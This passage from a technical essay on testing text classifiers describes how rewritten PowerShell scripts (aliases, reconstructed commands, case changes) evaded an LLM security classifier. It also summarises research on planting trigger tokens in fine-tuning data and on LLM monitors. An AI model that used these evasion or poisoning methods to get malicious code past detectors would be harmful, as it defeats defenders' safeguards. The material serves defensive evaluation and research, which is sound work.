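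Fetterman describes the patching as copying from the malicious script into the benign one, which would test whether these heads are enough to produce a malicious verdict. But the reported effects are reductions in the malicious margin, which one would expect from copying in the other direction. So they look more like evidence that the verdict depends on these heads than that the heads are enough to produce it.

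Llama uses much the same route. The same first-layer head recurred in 14 of the 18 pairs Fetterman traced, and the strongest late heads were again in layer 12, though some were different heads. On a subset of 74 pairs, patching four heads in Foundation-Sec changed about 25 verdicts, and patching a broader group changed no more. In Llama, the broader group changed 36 verdicts and a narrower group only 18. Fetterman therefore describes the route as inherited and then specialised. In this account, security training concentrated an existing detector in fewer heads and changed how later computation uses their output, rather than building a new detector.

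Earlier work on other tasks found a similar pattern. In *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023) took the ten McCoy classifiers that did best on a word-overlap test and the ten that did worst, then joined the early layers of one classifier to the remaining layers of another. Joining two classifiers from the same group barely reduced accuracy. Joining one of the best to one of the worst also barely reduced it, until the first classifier supplied more than about three quarters of the layers. The two groups apparently process text in similar ways until near the end.

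Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, fine-tuned language models on arithmetic and compared the parts of the network used for the task before and after. The connections between components changed two to three times as much as the components themselves, and the early layers changed very little. Wang and colleagues chose tasks on which the pretrained model did badly. They argue that when a model already does well, fine-tuning mainly strengthens its existing mechanisms. Llama already labelled most of Fetterman's scripts correctly, so one would expect an inherited route there. A classifier for a task that its pretrained model can't do may have quite different internal mechanisms.

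### Nineteen misses in 153 variants

On the 74 pairs in canonical form, Foundation-Sec was 100% accurate and Llama was 95.3% accurate. A developer choosing between the two on this evidence would pick Foundation-Sec.

Fetterman then built a benchmark from malicious scripts that the model had labelled correctly (seeds) and transformed versions of them (variants). Each transformation applied only to scripts containing the command it rewrites. Variants had to pass a syntax check or manual validation, and they had to keep the seed's web addresses, file paths and arguments so that they would still do the same thing.

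The variants came in three tiers. Direct rewrites replace a visible command with an equivalent form, such as a built-in alias. Reconstructions assemble the command or a string while the script runs, so the usual word never appears in the text. Case changes alter only capitalisation, which PowerShell ignores in command names.

| Tier | Transformation and family | Variants | Foundation-Sec misses | Llama misses |
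|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | Alias substitution, Invoke-WebRequest | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Direct | Indirect method call, DownloadString | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Direct | All others | 34 | 0 | 0 |
| Reconstruction | Command reconstruction, Invoke-Expression | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Reconstruction | All others | 42 | 0 | 0 |
| Case | Alternating case, Invoke-Expression | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Case | Lower case, Invoke-Expression | 4 | 1 | 0 |
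| Case | Changed case, alias of Invoke-Expression | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Case | All others | 51 | 0 | 0 |
| All | | 153 | 19 | 0 |

Foundation-Sec missed 19 of the variants (12%), and 16 of those were in four groups where it missed every variant. It missed none of the 127 variants in the three "all others" rows, even though some of them used encodings and other disguises that look more drastic than a change of capitals. So the model didn't fail on edits or obfuscation in general.

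The case changes are the most informative because they leave the command, its position and its arguments unchanged, and a human reader would recognise the word at once. Both models split text into tokens (the word fragments a language model reads) in the same way, so the splitting alone can't explain why only one failed.

Fetterman also looked inside Foundation-Sec on some of the missed variants and found that the layer-12 heads still responded to the malicious content. But feed-forward computation before layer 13 reversed the effect of their output, so it pushed the model toward "benign" instead of "malicious". Fetterman couldn't trace the reversal to a single block, and it seems to build up across layers 0 to 12.

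### A new prompt moved the misses

Since these are chat models, changing their instructions is much easier than retraining them. Fetterman tried a prompt that told the model to judge a script by its overall purpose instead of by individual constructs. With this prompt, Foundation-Sec went from missing all four alias substitutions to missing none.

But new misses appeared on disguised forms of Invoke-Expression. Of the 63 case variants, 43 don't involve that command's alias. Foundation-Sec missed 5 of these 43 under the original prompt and 12 under the new one. It missed all four alternating-case variants of Invoke-Expression under both prompts, while its misses on the four lower-case variants rose from one to four. It also missed four case variants of DownloadString, a download method, after missing none under the original prompt. Llama missed nothing under either prompt.

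A developer who tested only the alias substitution would have concluded that the prompt fixed the problem. It makes sense to rerun the whole suite after changing the prompt, just as after changing the classifier.

### The indicator-token sign test

Writing and checking variants takes work, so Fetterman proposes the indicator-token sign test to decide which command families to attack first. The test uses only canonical scripts. An indicator token is part of the suspicious command that defines a family, and its embedding is the list of numbers the network uses to represent it.

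1. Run both models on the malicious scripts in one family and record the margin $m(x)$ for each script $x$.
2. Replace the embedding of every indicator token with the average embedding over the model's whole vocabulary. The network then receives a neutral input where the command used to be. Call the altered script $\tilde x$.
3. Run both models again and average the change in margin over the $n$ scripts in the family:

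$$\Delta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{x}\left[m(\tilde x) - m(x)\right]$$

4. Flag the family if $\Delta$ is negative for the comparison model and positive for the specialised one.

A negative $\Delta$ means that the command shifted the classifier's output toward "malicious", as one would expect of a suspicious word. A positive $\Delta$ means that the command shifted the output away from "malicious".

For Invoke-WebRequest, $\Delta$ was −1.60 in Llama and +1.13 in Foundation-Sec, the only clear change of sign among the seven families. The margin rose for 14 of the 19 scripts in the family (73.7%). This was also the family in which all four alias substitutions succeeded, so Fetterman says the test correctly identified the weakness from canonical inputs alone.

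The evidence for the test is weaker than this suggests. Only four of the 19 misses were in the flagged family. Thirteen involved Invoke-Expression or its alias, which failed just as consistently but weren't flagged by the test. By Fetterman's count, which treats the alias as a separate family, three of the seven families had at least one transformation that always worked, so a random pick would have found one of those three 43% of the time.

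The explanation also doesn't easily account for the effect of aliases. If the full command makes Foundation-Sec less likely to flag a script, removing it should make the script easier to catch, and in the sign test it did. Yet replacing the command with an alias, which also removes it, made the script harder to catch. Fetterman argues that the alias also disrupts the evidence the model draws from the surrounding addresses and arguments, and that this effect is larger. That may be right, and the reversal inside the network is consistent with it. If so, a positive $\Delta$ doesn't by itself imply that an alias will evade detection.

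Llama, like the specialised model, can depend heavily on a word. For the largest family, the file-download method, neutralising the indicator lowered Llama's margin by 8.0, several times the effect in either model for Invoke-WebRequest. Even so, no variant evaded Llama.

Fetterman adds a second signal, a linear probe trained on Llama's internal state just before layer 13. The probe predicted the contributions of the four main layer-12 heads well, with correlations of 0.80 to 0.87. Its predictions of how much Foundation-Sec's verdict on each script depended on the late heads correlated at only 0.41 with the measured values, so they accounted for about 17% of the variation. Fetterman therefore recommends comparing family averages, not ranking individual scripts. *BEE Aware of Spuriousness* describes a related tool that looks for shortcuts by examining how fine-tuning has shifted a model's weights.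 Neither approach is meant to rely on held-out data.

The sign test seems worth running to decide which families to test first, since it needs only a few passes through each model. Its results don't justify skipping the families it doesn't flag.

### Two models with different histories

Fetterman attributes the misses to fine-tuning, but Foundation-Sec-8B-Instruct was not fine-tuned from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Both models come from Llama 3.1-8B, a pretrained model without chat training. Meta trained it for chat to make Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and Cisco separately trained it in two stages to make Foundation-Sec-8B-Instruct.

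In the first stage, described in *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Base-8B Technical Report*, Kassianik, Saglam and colleagues (2025) continued the pretraining on about 5.1 billion tokens of cybersecurity text, giving extra weight to high-quality material on attackers' tactics and techniques. In the second stage, described in *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report*, Weerawardhena, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) trained the resulting model to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer. Weerawardhena and colleagues thought this stage shouldn't try to teach new security knowledge, and left that to the pretraining.

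If Foundation-Sec learned to associate particular commands with malice, this therefore seems more likely to have happened during the continued pretraining than during what most developers would call fine-tuning. The comparison also reflects any differences between Meta's chat training and Cisco's. Meta's may have made Llama more cautious about suspicious code, in which case part of the gap would not come from security training.

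In a separate post on Cisco's blog, Fetterman explains that Foundation-Sec's training covered cybersecurity in general and didn't explicitly target PowerShell classification. So nobody trained it on labelled scripts from the source of the 74 pairs, and its 100% isn't strictly a held-out score. The claim that its training text tied certain tokens to maliciousness is inferred from the model's behaviour. This is plausible, because security writing mostly mentions these commands when describing attacks, but checking it directly would mean searching the 5.1 billion tokens of training text.

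A cleaner experiment would fine-tune Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on labelled scripts and run the benchmark before and after. Fetterman lists testing more security models and command families as next steps. The current results come from one pair of models, and the groups are so small that four misses out of four are compatible with a true miss rate as low as about 40%. Fetterman calls the results localised counterexamples and priorities for further attack, not estimates of how often evasion would succeed in practice.

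### Llama's false alarms

Llama's perfect record on the variants may be weaker evidence of robustness than it seems. According to Fetterman, Foundation-Sec did better on the canonical scripts because it misclassified fewer benign ones, not because it caught more malicious ones. Llama's 95.3% accuracy on the 148 scripts in the 74 pairs implies seven errors. If all seven were false alarms, Llama flagged more than 9% of the benign scripts.

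A model that flags more readily will also miss fewer variants, even if a rewrite lowers its margin by as much as another model's. On the malicious scripts, Llama's average margin was 8.15, against 3.75 for Foundation-Sec. Suppose a rewrite lowers both margins by 4. Llama's falls to 4.15, so it still labels the script malicious, but Foundation-Sec's falls to −0.25, so it misses it.

This can't be the whole explanation. Fetterman found that Llama's layer 13 signal still pointed toward "malicious" on scripts that Foundation-Sec missed, so the reversal seems specific to Foundation-Sec. But the benchmark contains only malicious variants, so a program that labelled every script malicious would also have missed none of them. Akhi's detector came close to this with encoded text.

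The comparison would be fairer if it also counted false alarms on benign scripts rewritten in the same ways. It would also be fairer to raise Llama's threshold until the model flags as few canonical benign scripts as Foundation-Sec does, and then count its misses again.

The accuracy figures come from the prompt about overall purpose, whereas the 19 misses come from the original prompt. The contrast still holds under the prompt about overall purpose, where Foundation-Sec missed at least 12 variants and Llama missed none. If the 74 pairs passed the same filter as the 293, Foundation-Sec's 100% accuracy is partly a result of that filtering.

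### How fine-tuning can distort pretrained features

There are general reasons to expect that fine-tuning could cause this kind of damage. The best-known account is *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022), which compares two ways of turning a pretrained network into a classifier. Full fine-tuning adjusts all the weights, while linear probing freezes the network and trains only a new output layer on its features, the numbers it computes for each input.

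On ten image benchmarks, fine-tuned classifiers averaged 85% accuracy on the training distribution, compared with 83% for linear probes. On shifted data, fine-tuned classifiers averaged 59% and linear probes 66%.

Kumar and colleagues explain this with a simplified network that computes $v^\top B x$, where $x$ is the input, the matrix $B$ turns it into features, and the vector $v$ is the output layer. Put the training inputs in the rows of a matrix $X$ and the correct outputs in $Y$. For squared error, the gradient that training follows when it adjusts $B$ is

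$$\nabla_B L = 2\,v\,(XB^\top v - Y)^\top X$$

If a direction $u$ never occurs in the training inputs, then $Xu = 0$ and the gradient multiplied by $u$ is zero, so training never changes how the network represents $u$. Training does change how the network represents directions that occur in the training inputs, and it fits the output layer $v$ to those changed features. When a later input contains $u$, the network still computes the old features for that direction, and the output layer no longer matches them.

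Suppose, for example, that the correct output is $2x_1 + 2x_2$ and the pretrained feature is $x_1 + x_2$, which is correct except for a factor of 2. In all the training data $x_2$ is zero, as it might be if it measured something that appears only in rewritten inputs. Linear probing learns the factor of 2 and is correct on every input. Fine-tuning from an output weight of zero, in very small steps, changes both the output weight and the coefficient of $x_1$. It ends with an output weight of about 1.25 and a feature of about $1.6x_1 + x_2$, so the classifier computes about $2x_1 + 1.25x_2$. This fits the training data perfectly but gives $x_2$ just over 60% of the correct weight.

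The problem arises because the output layer starts far from a good value, so fine-tuning changes the features to compensate. Kumar and colleagues therefore train the output layer first, with the rest of the network frozen, and then fine-tune everything. In the example, the second step changes nothing because the first has already brought the error to zero. In their experiments, this order beat ordinary fine-tuning by 1 point on the training distribution and 10 points on shifted data.

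They also state that full fine-tuning can do better than probing on the shifted data too if the pretrained features are poor or the shift is small. The mechanism applies most directly to a classifier with a new output layer, like McCoy's. Foundation-Sec answers in words and needs no new layer, so its misses must have a somewhat different cause.

A text classifier can depend on particular words even when the pretrained network is frozen, because a simple output layer can pick up surface wording from the frozen features. *False Sense of Security* (2025) trained several kinds of simple classifier to detect malicious prompts from a language model's internal activations. All reached 99.0% on the training distribution and fell to between about 23% and 30% on what the study calls cleaned datasets. Probes on models with and without chat training followed a similar pattern. In *Linear Separability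 of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026), a probe for dishonest answers separated the two classes almost perfectly on the original questions. When the same questions were reworded, its AUC was between 0.52 and 0.59, barely above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

### Planting a word in the training data

The most direct evidence that fine-tuning can create a dependence comes from experiments that deliberately add a cue to the training data. In *LoRA Users Beware*, Mateos Salles, Goyal and colleagues (2025) inserted a meaningless token, such as a date, into training texts with one particular label. They then fine-tuned language models with LoRA, a method that needs relatively little compute because it keeps the original weights unchanged and trains only small matrices added to them.

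In one experiment, researchers put the same date in every training text with a chosen label, then in all 25,000 test texts. A model trained with the date in class 0 assigned 24,686 of the test texts to class 0, and one trained with it in class 1 assigned 24,488 to class 1. The base model had split them 14,003 to 10,997. Only the date's class differed between the two training runs, so fine-tuning must have caused the dependence on the date.

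This is an extreme case, because a word is rarely perfectly associated with a label in real data. Mateos Salles and colleagues also tried a weaker association, in which only half of the texts with the label contained planted tokens, but each of those texts contained more of them. They measured how much accuracy rose when the test set also contained the tokens. On film reviews, with the smallest LoRA matrices, it rose by 20.1 points for a model with 22 million weights and 0.95 points for Llama-3-8B. A model with 24 billion weights gained 12.3 points on the film reviews, and Llama-3-8B gained 3.5 points on a set of common-sense questions. Larger size evidently doesn't reliably protect a model, and a developer can't predict the effect on a new dataset from the effect on another.

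They also tried to remove the planted tokens by having language models paraphrase the texts. This mostly removed stray markup but often kept dates and country names, because they read like part of the content. Real command names would presumably survive too, since they are part of what the script does.

### When fine-tuning makes a classifier steadier

Fine-tuning can also make a classifier less sensitive to wording, most clearly to the wording of its instructions. *Evaluating Generalization and Representation Stability in Small LMs* (2025) gave small language models the same film reviews with differently phrased requests for a verdict. The phrasing affected accuracy at first, but this effect disappeared after the models were fine-tuned on one phrasing. Similarly, in *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?* (2026), a model fine-tuned to watch for misbehaviour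 by other AI systems gave more consistent verdicts than its base model when the researchers changed the answer format or paraphrased the instructions.

These studies varied the instructions, whereas attackers usually control the content. A classifier can learn to ignore how the developer phrases the question and still depend on how a command is spelt in the script. Foundation-Sec remained sensitive to both, possibly because it was not trained on this particular task.

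Some fine-tuned classifiers also cope well with altered content. *When Informal Text Breaks NLI* (2026) tested how well models judge whether one sentence implies another after slang, emoji or noise is added. A fine-tuned RoBERTa-large was more accurate in nearly every condition than GPT-4o-mini, a general chat model with no training on the task. ELECTRA-small, a much smaller fine-tuned model, was significantly worse than GPT-4o-mini on three of the altered versions of one dataset until its training included altered text. These results compare accuracy rather than how often predictions flip, so a fine-tuned model that starts with higher accuracy can lose more of it and still score higher.

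However, *Towards Reliable Multilingual LLMs-as-a-Judge* (2026), a study of language models that grade other models' answers, found that large models without task-specific training were preferable outside the domain of the fine-tuning data. Specialised guard models for AI agents also vary, as Demirkiran and Ernstberger's two guards did when the same actions were given as shell commands. Whether fine-tuning helps or hurts seems to depend on the pretrained model, the cues that the training examples tie to the labels, and the kind of change the tester makes.

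A developer can determine whether a particular classifier's weakness came from fine-tuning, and more cleanly than Fetterman could, because the developer usually has the exact parent model. If the parent can't classify by following a prompt, an output layer trained on its frozen features is a usable substitute. The developer sets both models' thresholds to give the same false-positive rate on canonical inputs, then runs both on the same harmful and harmless seeds and variants. Variants that only the fine-tuned model misses point to something it learned from the new training data, which the developer can change. If both models miss the same variants, the weakness probably predates the fine-tuning, and changing the order or method of training is less likely to remove it.

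## Deciding which changes must leave the label alone and which must change it

A developer who compares a fine-tuned classifier with its parent on rewritten inputs has to know the correct label of every variant. Fetterman could mostly rely on PowerShell, which runs a command the same way regardless of capitalisation. Few tasks have rules that clear, so the developer has to decide beforehand which changes should leave the label alone, which should change it, and under what conditions. If these decisions are wrong, the tests will count correct predictions as errors.

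### The requirement

Let $h$ be the true labelling, which gives each input its correct label under the rules of the task. Some inputs have no correct label. In *The King is Naked*, La Malfa and Kwiatkowska (2021) give the example of a risotto recipe submitted to a film-review classifier, and let their idealised labeller reject it. A transformation that turns reviews into nonsense does not belong in the test, because the resulting inputs have no correct label either.

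Each transformation $T$ has a precondition. Let $D_T$ be the set of inputs that have a correct label and meet the precondition. Then $T$ is label-preserving for the task if

$$h(T(x)) = h(x) \quad \text{for every } x \in D_T$$

The transformation set consists of the label-preserving transformations that the developer requires the classifier to withstand. The developer should also have a reason to expect each one. Writing every fifth word backwards probably preserves the sentiment of a film review, but the classifier doesn't need to handle that change if nobody will ever send such a review.

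The precondition matters because a change may preserve the label only when it is limited to certain parts of the input. Changing the case of PowerShell command names preserves the label, but changing the case of a whole script may not, because scripts can contain text in base64, an encoding in which "a" and "A" stand for different values. The altered text would decode to garbage, and a malicious script might stop being malicious.

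### Metamorphic testing

The idea of testing with related inputs comes from testing ordinary software. For many programs, the correct output is hard to determine, which software engineers call the oracle problem. Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998), in *Metamorphic Testing*, proposed running the program again on a related input and checking whether the two outputs are consistent.

One of their examples is a program that finds the shortest route between two points in a network. Suppose it reports a distance of 34 from point c to point a, which is hard to verify in a large network. If every link runs both ways, the shortest distance from a to c must also be 34, so any other answer reveals an error. Chen and colleagues note that this check doesn't work for networks with one-way links, where the way back may be longer. They also give a check that works for both kinds of network. The tester picks a point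 on the reported route and confirms that the shortest distances from c to that point and from that point to a add up to 34.

Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, write the general form of such a rule, called a metamorphic relation, as

$$\mathcal{R}_i(x_1,\dots,x_n) \Rightarrow \mathcal{R}_o(f(x_1),\dots,f(x_n))$$

If the inputs satisfy the relation $\mathcal{R}_i$, the outputs of the program $f$ must satisfy the relation $\mathcal{R}_o$. For a label-preserving transformation $T$, $\mathcal{R}_i$ holds when $x_1$ meets the precondition and $x_2 = T(x_1)$, and $\mathcal{R}_o$ holds when the two labels are equal. Other relations require the outputs to differ, or one to be stronger than the other. Cho and colleagues collected 191 relations for language tasks from 44 papers, and the most common requirement was that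 the outputs be the same, followed by the requirement that they differ.

They ran 36 of these relations on three language models and checked 967 apparent failures by hand. About 62% were real errors. The most common reason for a false alarm was a transformation that had changed the text too much or too little. In one case, a typo generator turned "capital" into "apitpul" in a question about Chile. (They sampled equally from every combination of model, task and relation, so 62% isn't the share among all failures.)

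False alarms make up a larger share of the flips as the classifier gets better. Suppose a transformation meant to preserve the label actually changes the correct label in 2% of cases, and the classifier gets all of those right. Its predictions flip correctly in those cases, but the test counts the flips as errors. If the classifier also flips wrongly on 10% of the other variants, about a sixth of its flips are false alarms. If it improves until it flips wrongly on only 1% of them, the share rises to two thirds.

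### One edit, several tasks

*Sibylvariant Transformations for Robust Text Classification* (2022) points out that whether a transformation preserves the label depends on the task. For example, inserting random words into an article usually leaves its topic unchanged but can make a grammatical sentence ungrammatical.

| Edit | Leaves the label alone | Can change the label |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the case of letters | Is this PowerShell command malicious? | How strong is the feeling in this review? |
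| Rewriting in plainer words | What is this article about? | Is this letter formal? |
| Replacing one city with another | Is this tweet positive? | Which city does this customer want to visit? |
| Replacing a word with a synonym | What is the tallest building? | How strong is the feeling in this review? |
| Inserting random words | What is this article about? | Is this sentence grammatical? |

The rewritten letter means the same as the original but may have a different label. Changing the city in the tweet changes what it states but not its mood, so its label stays the same. Whether a change preserves meaning is therefore only a rough guide to whether it preserves the label, and the developer has to check the label itself.

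Whether an edit should change the label also depends on the set of possible labels. The catalogue compiled by Cho and colleagues contains two relations about letter case in sentiment analysis. In one, reversing the case of every letter should leave the result unchanged, and in the other, putting nouns and adjectives in capitals should make the sentiment stronger. Both edits preserve the label if the classifier only outputs "positive" or "negative", but if it predicts a star rating, "the food was GREAT" might deserve an extra star.

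Whether an edit should change the label can also depend on where the edit is made. Ribeiro and colleagues tested classifiers that decide whether two questions are duplicates. Changing a person's name in both questions should not change the label, but changing "England" to "Turkey" in only one of two duplicate questions about England's population should change it to "not duplicate".

For safety classifiers, the correct label depends partly on policy. Suppose an operator wants to block every prompt in base64 because ordinary users don't need it. Under that rule, encoding a harmless prompt changes its correct label. After the extra training, Akhi's detector classified most harmless encoded prompts as malicious, which is correct under this rule but a serious fault under a rule based only on what the prompt requests. Testing can't settle which rule is right, so the operator needs to choose one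 before anyone builds the variants.

### Small edits can change the label

It would be easier to require the classifier to keep the same label after every sufficiently small edit, without naming any transformations. Much research on image classifiers does this by allowing any change to the pixels below some limit, on the assumption that people would still see the same thing. For text, the limit might be on the number of altered letters or the distance between word embeddings.

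A small edit or a substitution with a similar embedding can still change the label. "The film is not good" and "the film is now good" differ by one letter but have opposite meanings. La Malfa and Kwiatkowska note that "good" and "bad" often have similar embeddings because they occur in similar contexts, so a classifier trained to ignore nearby substitutions may learn to ignore the difference between praise and criticism. Tests that only replace individual words also miss many harmless changes. A classifier that labels "the movie was good" correctly with every synonym swapped in may still fail on "an enjoyable thriller".

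Perhaps a cleverer measure of distance would work. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, show why this is a lot to ask. Call a distance aligned with the task if, for every input $x$, each input $x_1$ with the same label as $x$ is closer than each input $x_2$ with a different label:

$$\mathrm{dist}(x, x_1) < \mathrm{dist}(x, x_2)$$

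Anyone who had such a distance could classify every input perfectly without the classifier, by keeping one correctly labelled example of each class and giving each new input the label of the nearest example. Finding an aligned distance is therefore as hard as solving the task.

### Where the transformations come from

The developer therefore has to list the transformations one at a time and give a reason for each. The best reason is a written rule. A programming language defines which changes preserve a program's behaviour, so consistently renaming a variable or using a built-in alias needs little further argument. Labelling guidelines can also supply the rule. If the guidelines for a complaints classifier state that the product doesn't matter, replacing a kettle with a toaster preserves the label.

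Developers can find more changes that should leave the label alone by looking at the formats a classifier will receive in deployment. If a guard model will see an agent's actions as shell commands, it should give an action the same label after conversion from JSON to a shell command, even if every example in its training set is JSON. A classifier of customer messages may receive emails with quoted replies, text from a web form and automatic transcripts of phone calls. The developer can usually list these formats by asking whoever runs the system.

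Logs and other real data show how people vary their writing within a format, such as which words they misspell, what they abbreviate, or which edits programmers commonly make to code. They also give a rough estimate of each form's current share of the inputs. But logs only record past behaviour, and an attacker or a new group of users may write in ways that don't appear in them.

For attacks, effort is a better guide to which transformations to prioritize than past frequency. Dalvi and colleagues' model of spam implies that easy transformations deserve priority even if nobody has used them yet. Changing capitals or encoding a prompt takes seconds. Splitting a request across several innocent-looking documents takes more effort and may also make the language model less likely to carry out the request.

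### Realistic attacks

Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, set out four constraints that decide whether an attack is realistic. They had malware in mind, where it's easy to calculate which numerical features would fool a classifier but much harder to build a working program that has those features. The designer of an attack should specify:

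- Which transformations are available. The attacker may be able to add code to a program, for example, but not safely remove any.
- Which semantics the transformation must preserve. Malware that no longer does its job is useless to the attacker.
- What makes the result plausible to a person who inspects it.
- Which preprocessing the attack must survive, such as a tool that strips out unused code before the classifier runs.

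No program can decide in every case whether two programs behave the same way, so Pierazzi and colleagues define preserved semantics through tests. An original $z$ and an altered version $z'$ count as equivalent if they behave the same in every test $\tau$ of a chosen suite $\Upsilon$:

$$[\![z]\!]^{\tau} = [\![z']\!]^{\tau} \quad \text{for all } \tau \in \Upsilon$$

Passing the test suite shows that two scripts are equivalent only in the behavior the suite checks. For example, a script that passes a test for contacting the right web address may still fail to run what it downloads.

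The last constraint rules out some attacks that otherwise seem effective. One earlier attack on Android malware detectors only added entries to the manifest, the file in which an app declares the permissions it wants. A simple check for unused permissions could undo it. For a classifier, meeting this constraint means testing the whole system, including any step that cleans up the input. If that step converts lookalike characters to ordinary letters, the lookalikes never reach the classifier, so it does no harm if the classifier fails on them when tested alone.

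Attackers can produce many evasive examples that meet all four constraints. Using an attack designed to meet them, Pierazzi and colleagues automatically produced thousands of altered Android apps that evaded a well-known malware classifier and a hardened version of it. Each app took a few minutes on average.

The constraints need some adjusting when the aim is a test suite rather than an attack. Plausibility matters little if no person reads the inputs. Although an attacker disguises only harmful inputs, a tester should apply the same transformations to harmless ones too.

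### CheckList

Testers can also derive transformations from a list of the abilities that a task requires. Ribeiro and colleagues, whose airline tweets supplied the earlier examples of typos and place names, organised such a list into a method called CheckList. The tester draws a table whose rows are linguistic capabilities, such as vocabulary, negation, names of people and places, or the order of events, and whose columns are three types of test.

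A minimum functionality test is a set of simple examples with known labels, often generated by swapping verbs and nouns in a template such as "I didn't love the food." It resembles a unit test, which checks one small piece of a program. An invariance test applies a label-preserving transformation and checks that the prediction stays the same. A directional expectation test applies an edit and checks that the prediction moves in a known direction, or at least doesn't move in the opposite one. For instance, adding "You are lame" to a tweet shouldn't make the predicted sentiment more positive.

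Ribeiro and colleagues illustrated the table with failure rates for Google's commercial sentiment service in late 2019:

| Capability | Minimum functionality | Invariance | Directional expectation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 15.0% | 16.2% | 34.6% |
| Names of people and places | 0.0% | 20.8% | – |
| Negation | 76.4% | – | – |

The row for names shows why the columns are useful. The service made no errors on the simple examples but changed its verdict on a fifth of the tweets when only the location changed. (For invariance tests, a change counted as a failure only if the predicted probability also moved by more than 0.1.)

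Negation at the end of a sentence was harder still. On sentences like "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't", the services from Microsoft, Google and Amazon failed between 90% and 100% of the time. The fine-tuned BERT failed 84.8% of the time, although it was 91.5% accurate on the sentences containing negation in its own held-out data. These systems are long out of date, but the gap between BERT's two results shows how a held-out score can miss a weakness even when it is limited to a single phenomenon, such as negation.

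There is also some evidence that the list of capabilities is useful. Ribeiro and colleagues asked 18 people with experience in language processing to test a duplicate-question classifier for two hours. Those without help wrote 5.8 tests on average and found 2.2 bugs they considered worth fixing. Those given short descriptions of the capabilities wrote 10.2 tests and found 5.5 such bugs. A third group, which also had tools for generating examples from templates, found 6.2. With six people in each group, the difference between 5.5 and 6.2 means little, but the list seems to have helped. This study covered only minimum functionality tests. In a separate session of about five hours, the team behind Microsoft's sentiment service used all three types of test and found many bugs it hadn't known about.

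### Why a suite needs edits that change the label

A useless classifier that gives every input the same label passes every invariance test, because its label never changes. Llama's perfect record on the PowerShell variants raised a milder version of this problem.

Consistency is a poor guide to correctness in less extreme cases too. In about 27% of the tests run by Cho and colleagues, the metamorphic relation held even though the model's answer to the original input was wrong. A model that misunderstands a sentence will often misunderstand its variant in the same way. In another 11% of the tests, the original answer was right but the relation failed. A labelled test on the originals alone would have missed these failures.

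To catch a classifier that ignores too much, the suite needs edits after which the correct label is different. Write the requirement as

$$h(T(x)) = g_T(h(x)) \quad \text{for every } x \in D_T$$

where $g_T$ says what each label should become. For a label-preserving transformation, $g_T$ leaves every label as it is. For the negation of a film review, it might turn "positive" into "negative". A classifier that always gives the same answer gets exactly one member of each such pair wrong.

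In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) built tests of this kind for ten datasets. A contrast set is a group of inputs close to an original test item, usually with a different correct label. For example, an editor turned a negative film review into a positive one by keeping the opening, changing "the premise is promising" to "the premise is perfect", describing the gags as hilarious, and saying that the film connects with its audience. The paper measures contrast consistency, the share of sets in which the classifier labels the original and all its edited versions correctly.

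A fine-tuned BERT was 93.8% accurate on the original film reviews and 84.2% on the edited ones, with a consistency of 77.8%. People did almost equally well on both (94.3% and 93.9%), so the edited reviews weren't simply harder. Model accuracy fell more on most of the other datasets.

A parser, a program that works out the grammatical structure of sentences, has to decide which word a phrase belongs to. In "They demanded talks with local US commanders", the last phrase belongs to "talks", but in "They demanded talks with great urgency", it belongs to "demanded". One parser got both versions right in only 17.3% of such pairs. Because there are only two reasonable choices, it must have nearly always given the same answer whatever the phrase said, so it would have scored very well on an invariance test, which rewards answers that stay the same.

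Label-changing edits are usually harder to automate, because a program that could reliably turn a positive review negative, or the reverse, would have to understand the review. Gardner and colleagues had experts write the edits by hand, which took one to three minutes each for most datasets. They recommend that editors not look at a model's answers while working, because doing so would make the test reflect that model's quirks. They also stress that a contrast set can show that a classifier makes mistakes near some input but can't confirm that it makes none, because nobody can write out every nearby input.

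### Robustness that goes too far

Training a classifier to ignore changes can make it ignore differences that matter. Tramèr and colleagues call this excessive invariance. In their terms, an altered input $x^*$ within a distance $\varepsilon$ of a correctly labelled $x$ can expose either of two faults:

$$\text{excessive sensitivity:}\quad f(x^*) \neq f(x) \ \text{ although } \ h(x^*) = h(x)$$

$$\text{excessive invariance:}\quad f(x^*) = f(x) \ \text{ although } \ h(x^*) \neq h(x)$$

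If the limit $\varepsilon$ is large enough to include edits that change the true label, a classifier that never changes its answer within the limit will miss those label changes. If the limit is small enough to exclude such edits, the classifier may still wrongly change its answer on larger edits that preserve the label.

They demonstrated this on MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images. One published classifier had a mathematical proof that its prediction would match the test-set label on at least 87% of images, even if someone changed every pixel by up to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. One of the researchers edited 50 images by hand within that limit, trying to turn each digit into another. For 88% of the edited images, at least 70% of the people who saw the image agreed on a new digit. The classifier's prediction matched the human label on only 12% of the 50 images. The proof was correct,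 but the behaviour it guaranteed was wrong when an edit changed the digit, because the label should have changed too.

Other hardened classifiers had the same weakness. At the same limit, on the automatically edited images where people saw a new digit, five hardened classifiers agreed with people 8% to 27% of the time, compared with 51% for an ordinary network. Training on slightly rotated and shifted digits, which keep their labels, made the hardened classifiers agree with people more often, but those trained to withstand large pixel changes still did worse than the ordinary network.

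These results are about images, and pixel limits have no exact counterpart in text, but the same problem exists there. A developer who trains on paraphrases without noticing that some drop a "not" is teaching the classifier to ignore negation, and an invariance test built from the same paraphrases would score the classifier higher for doing so.

### Matched harmful and harmless prompts

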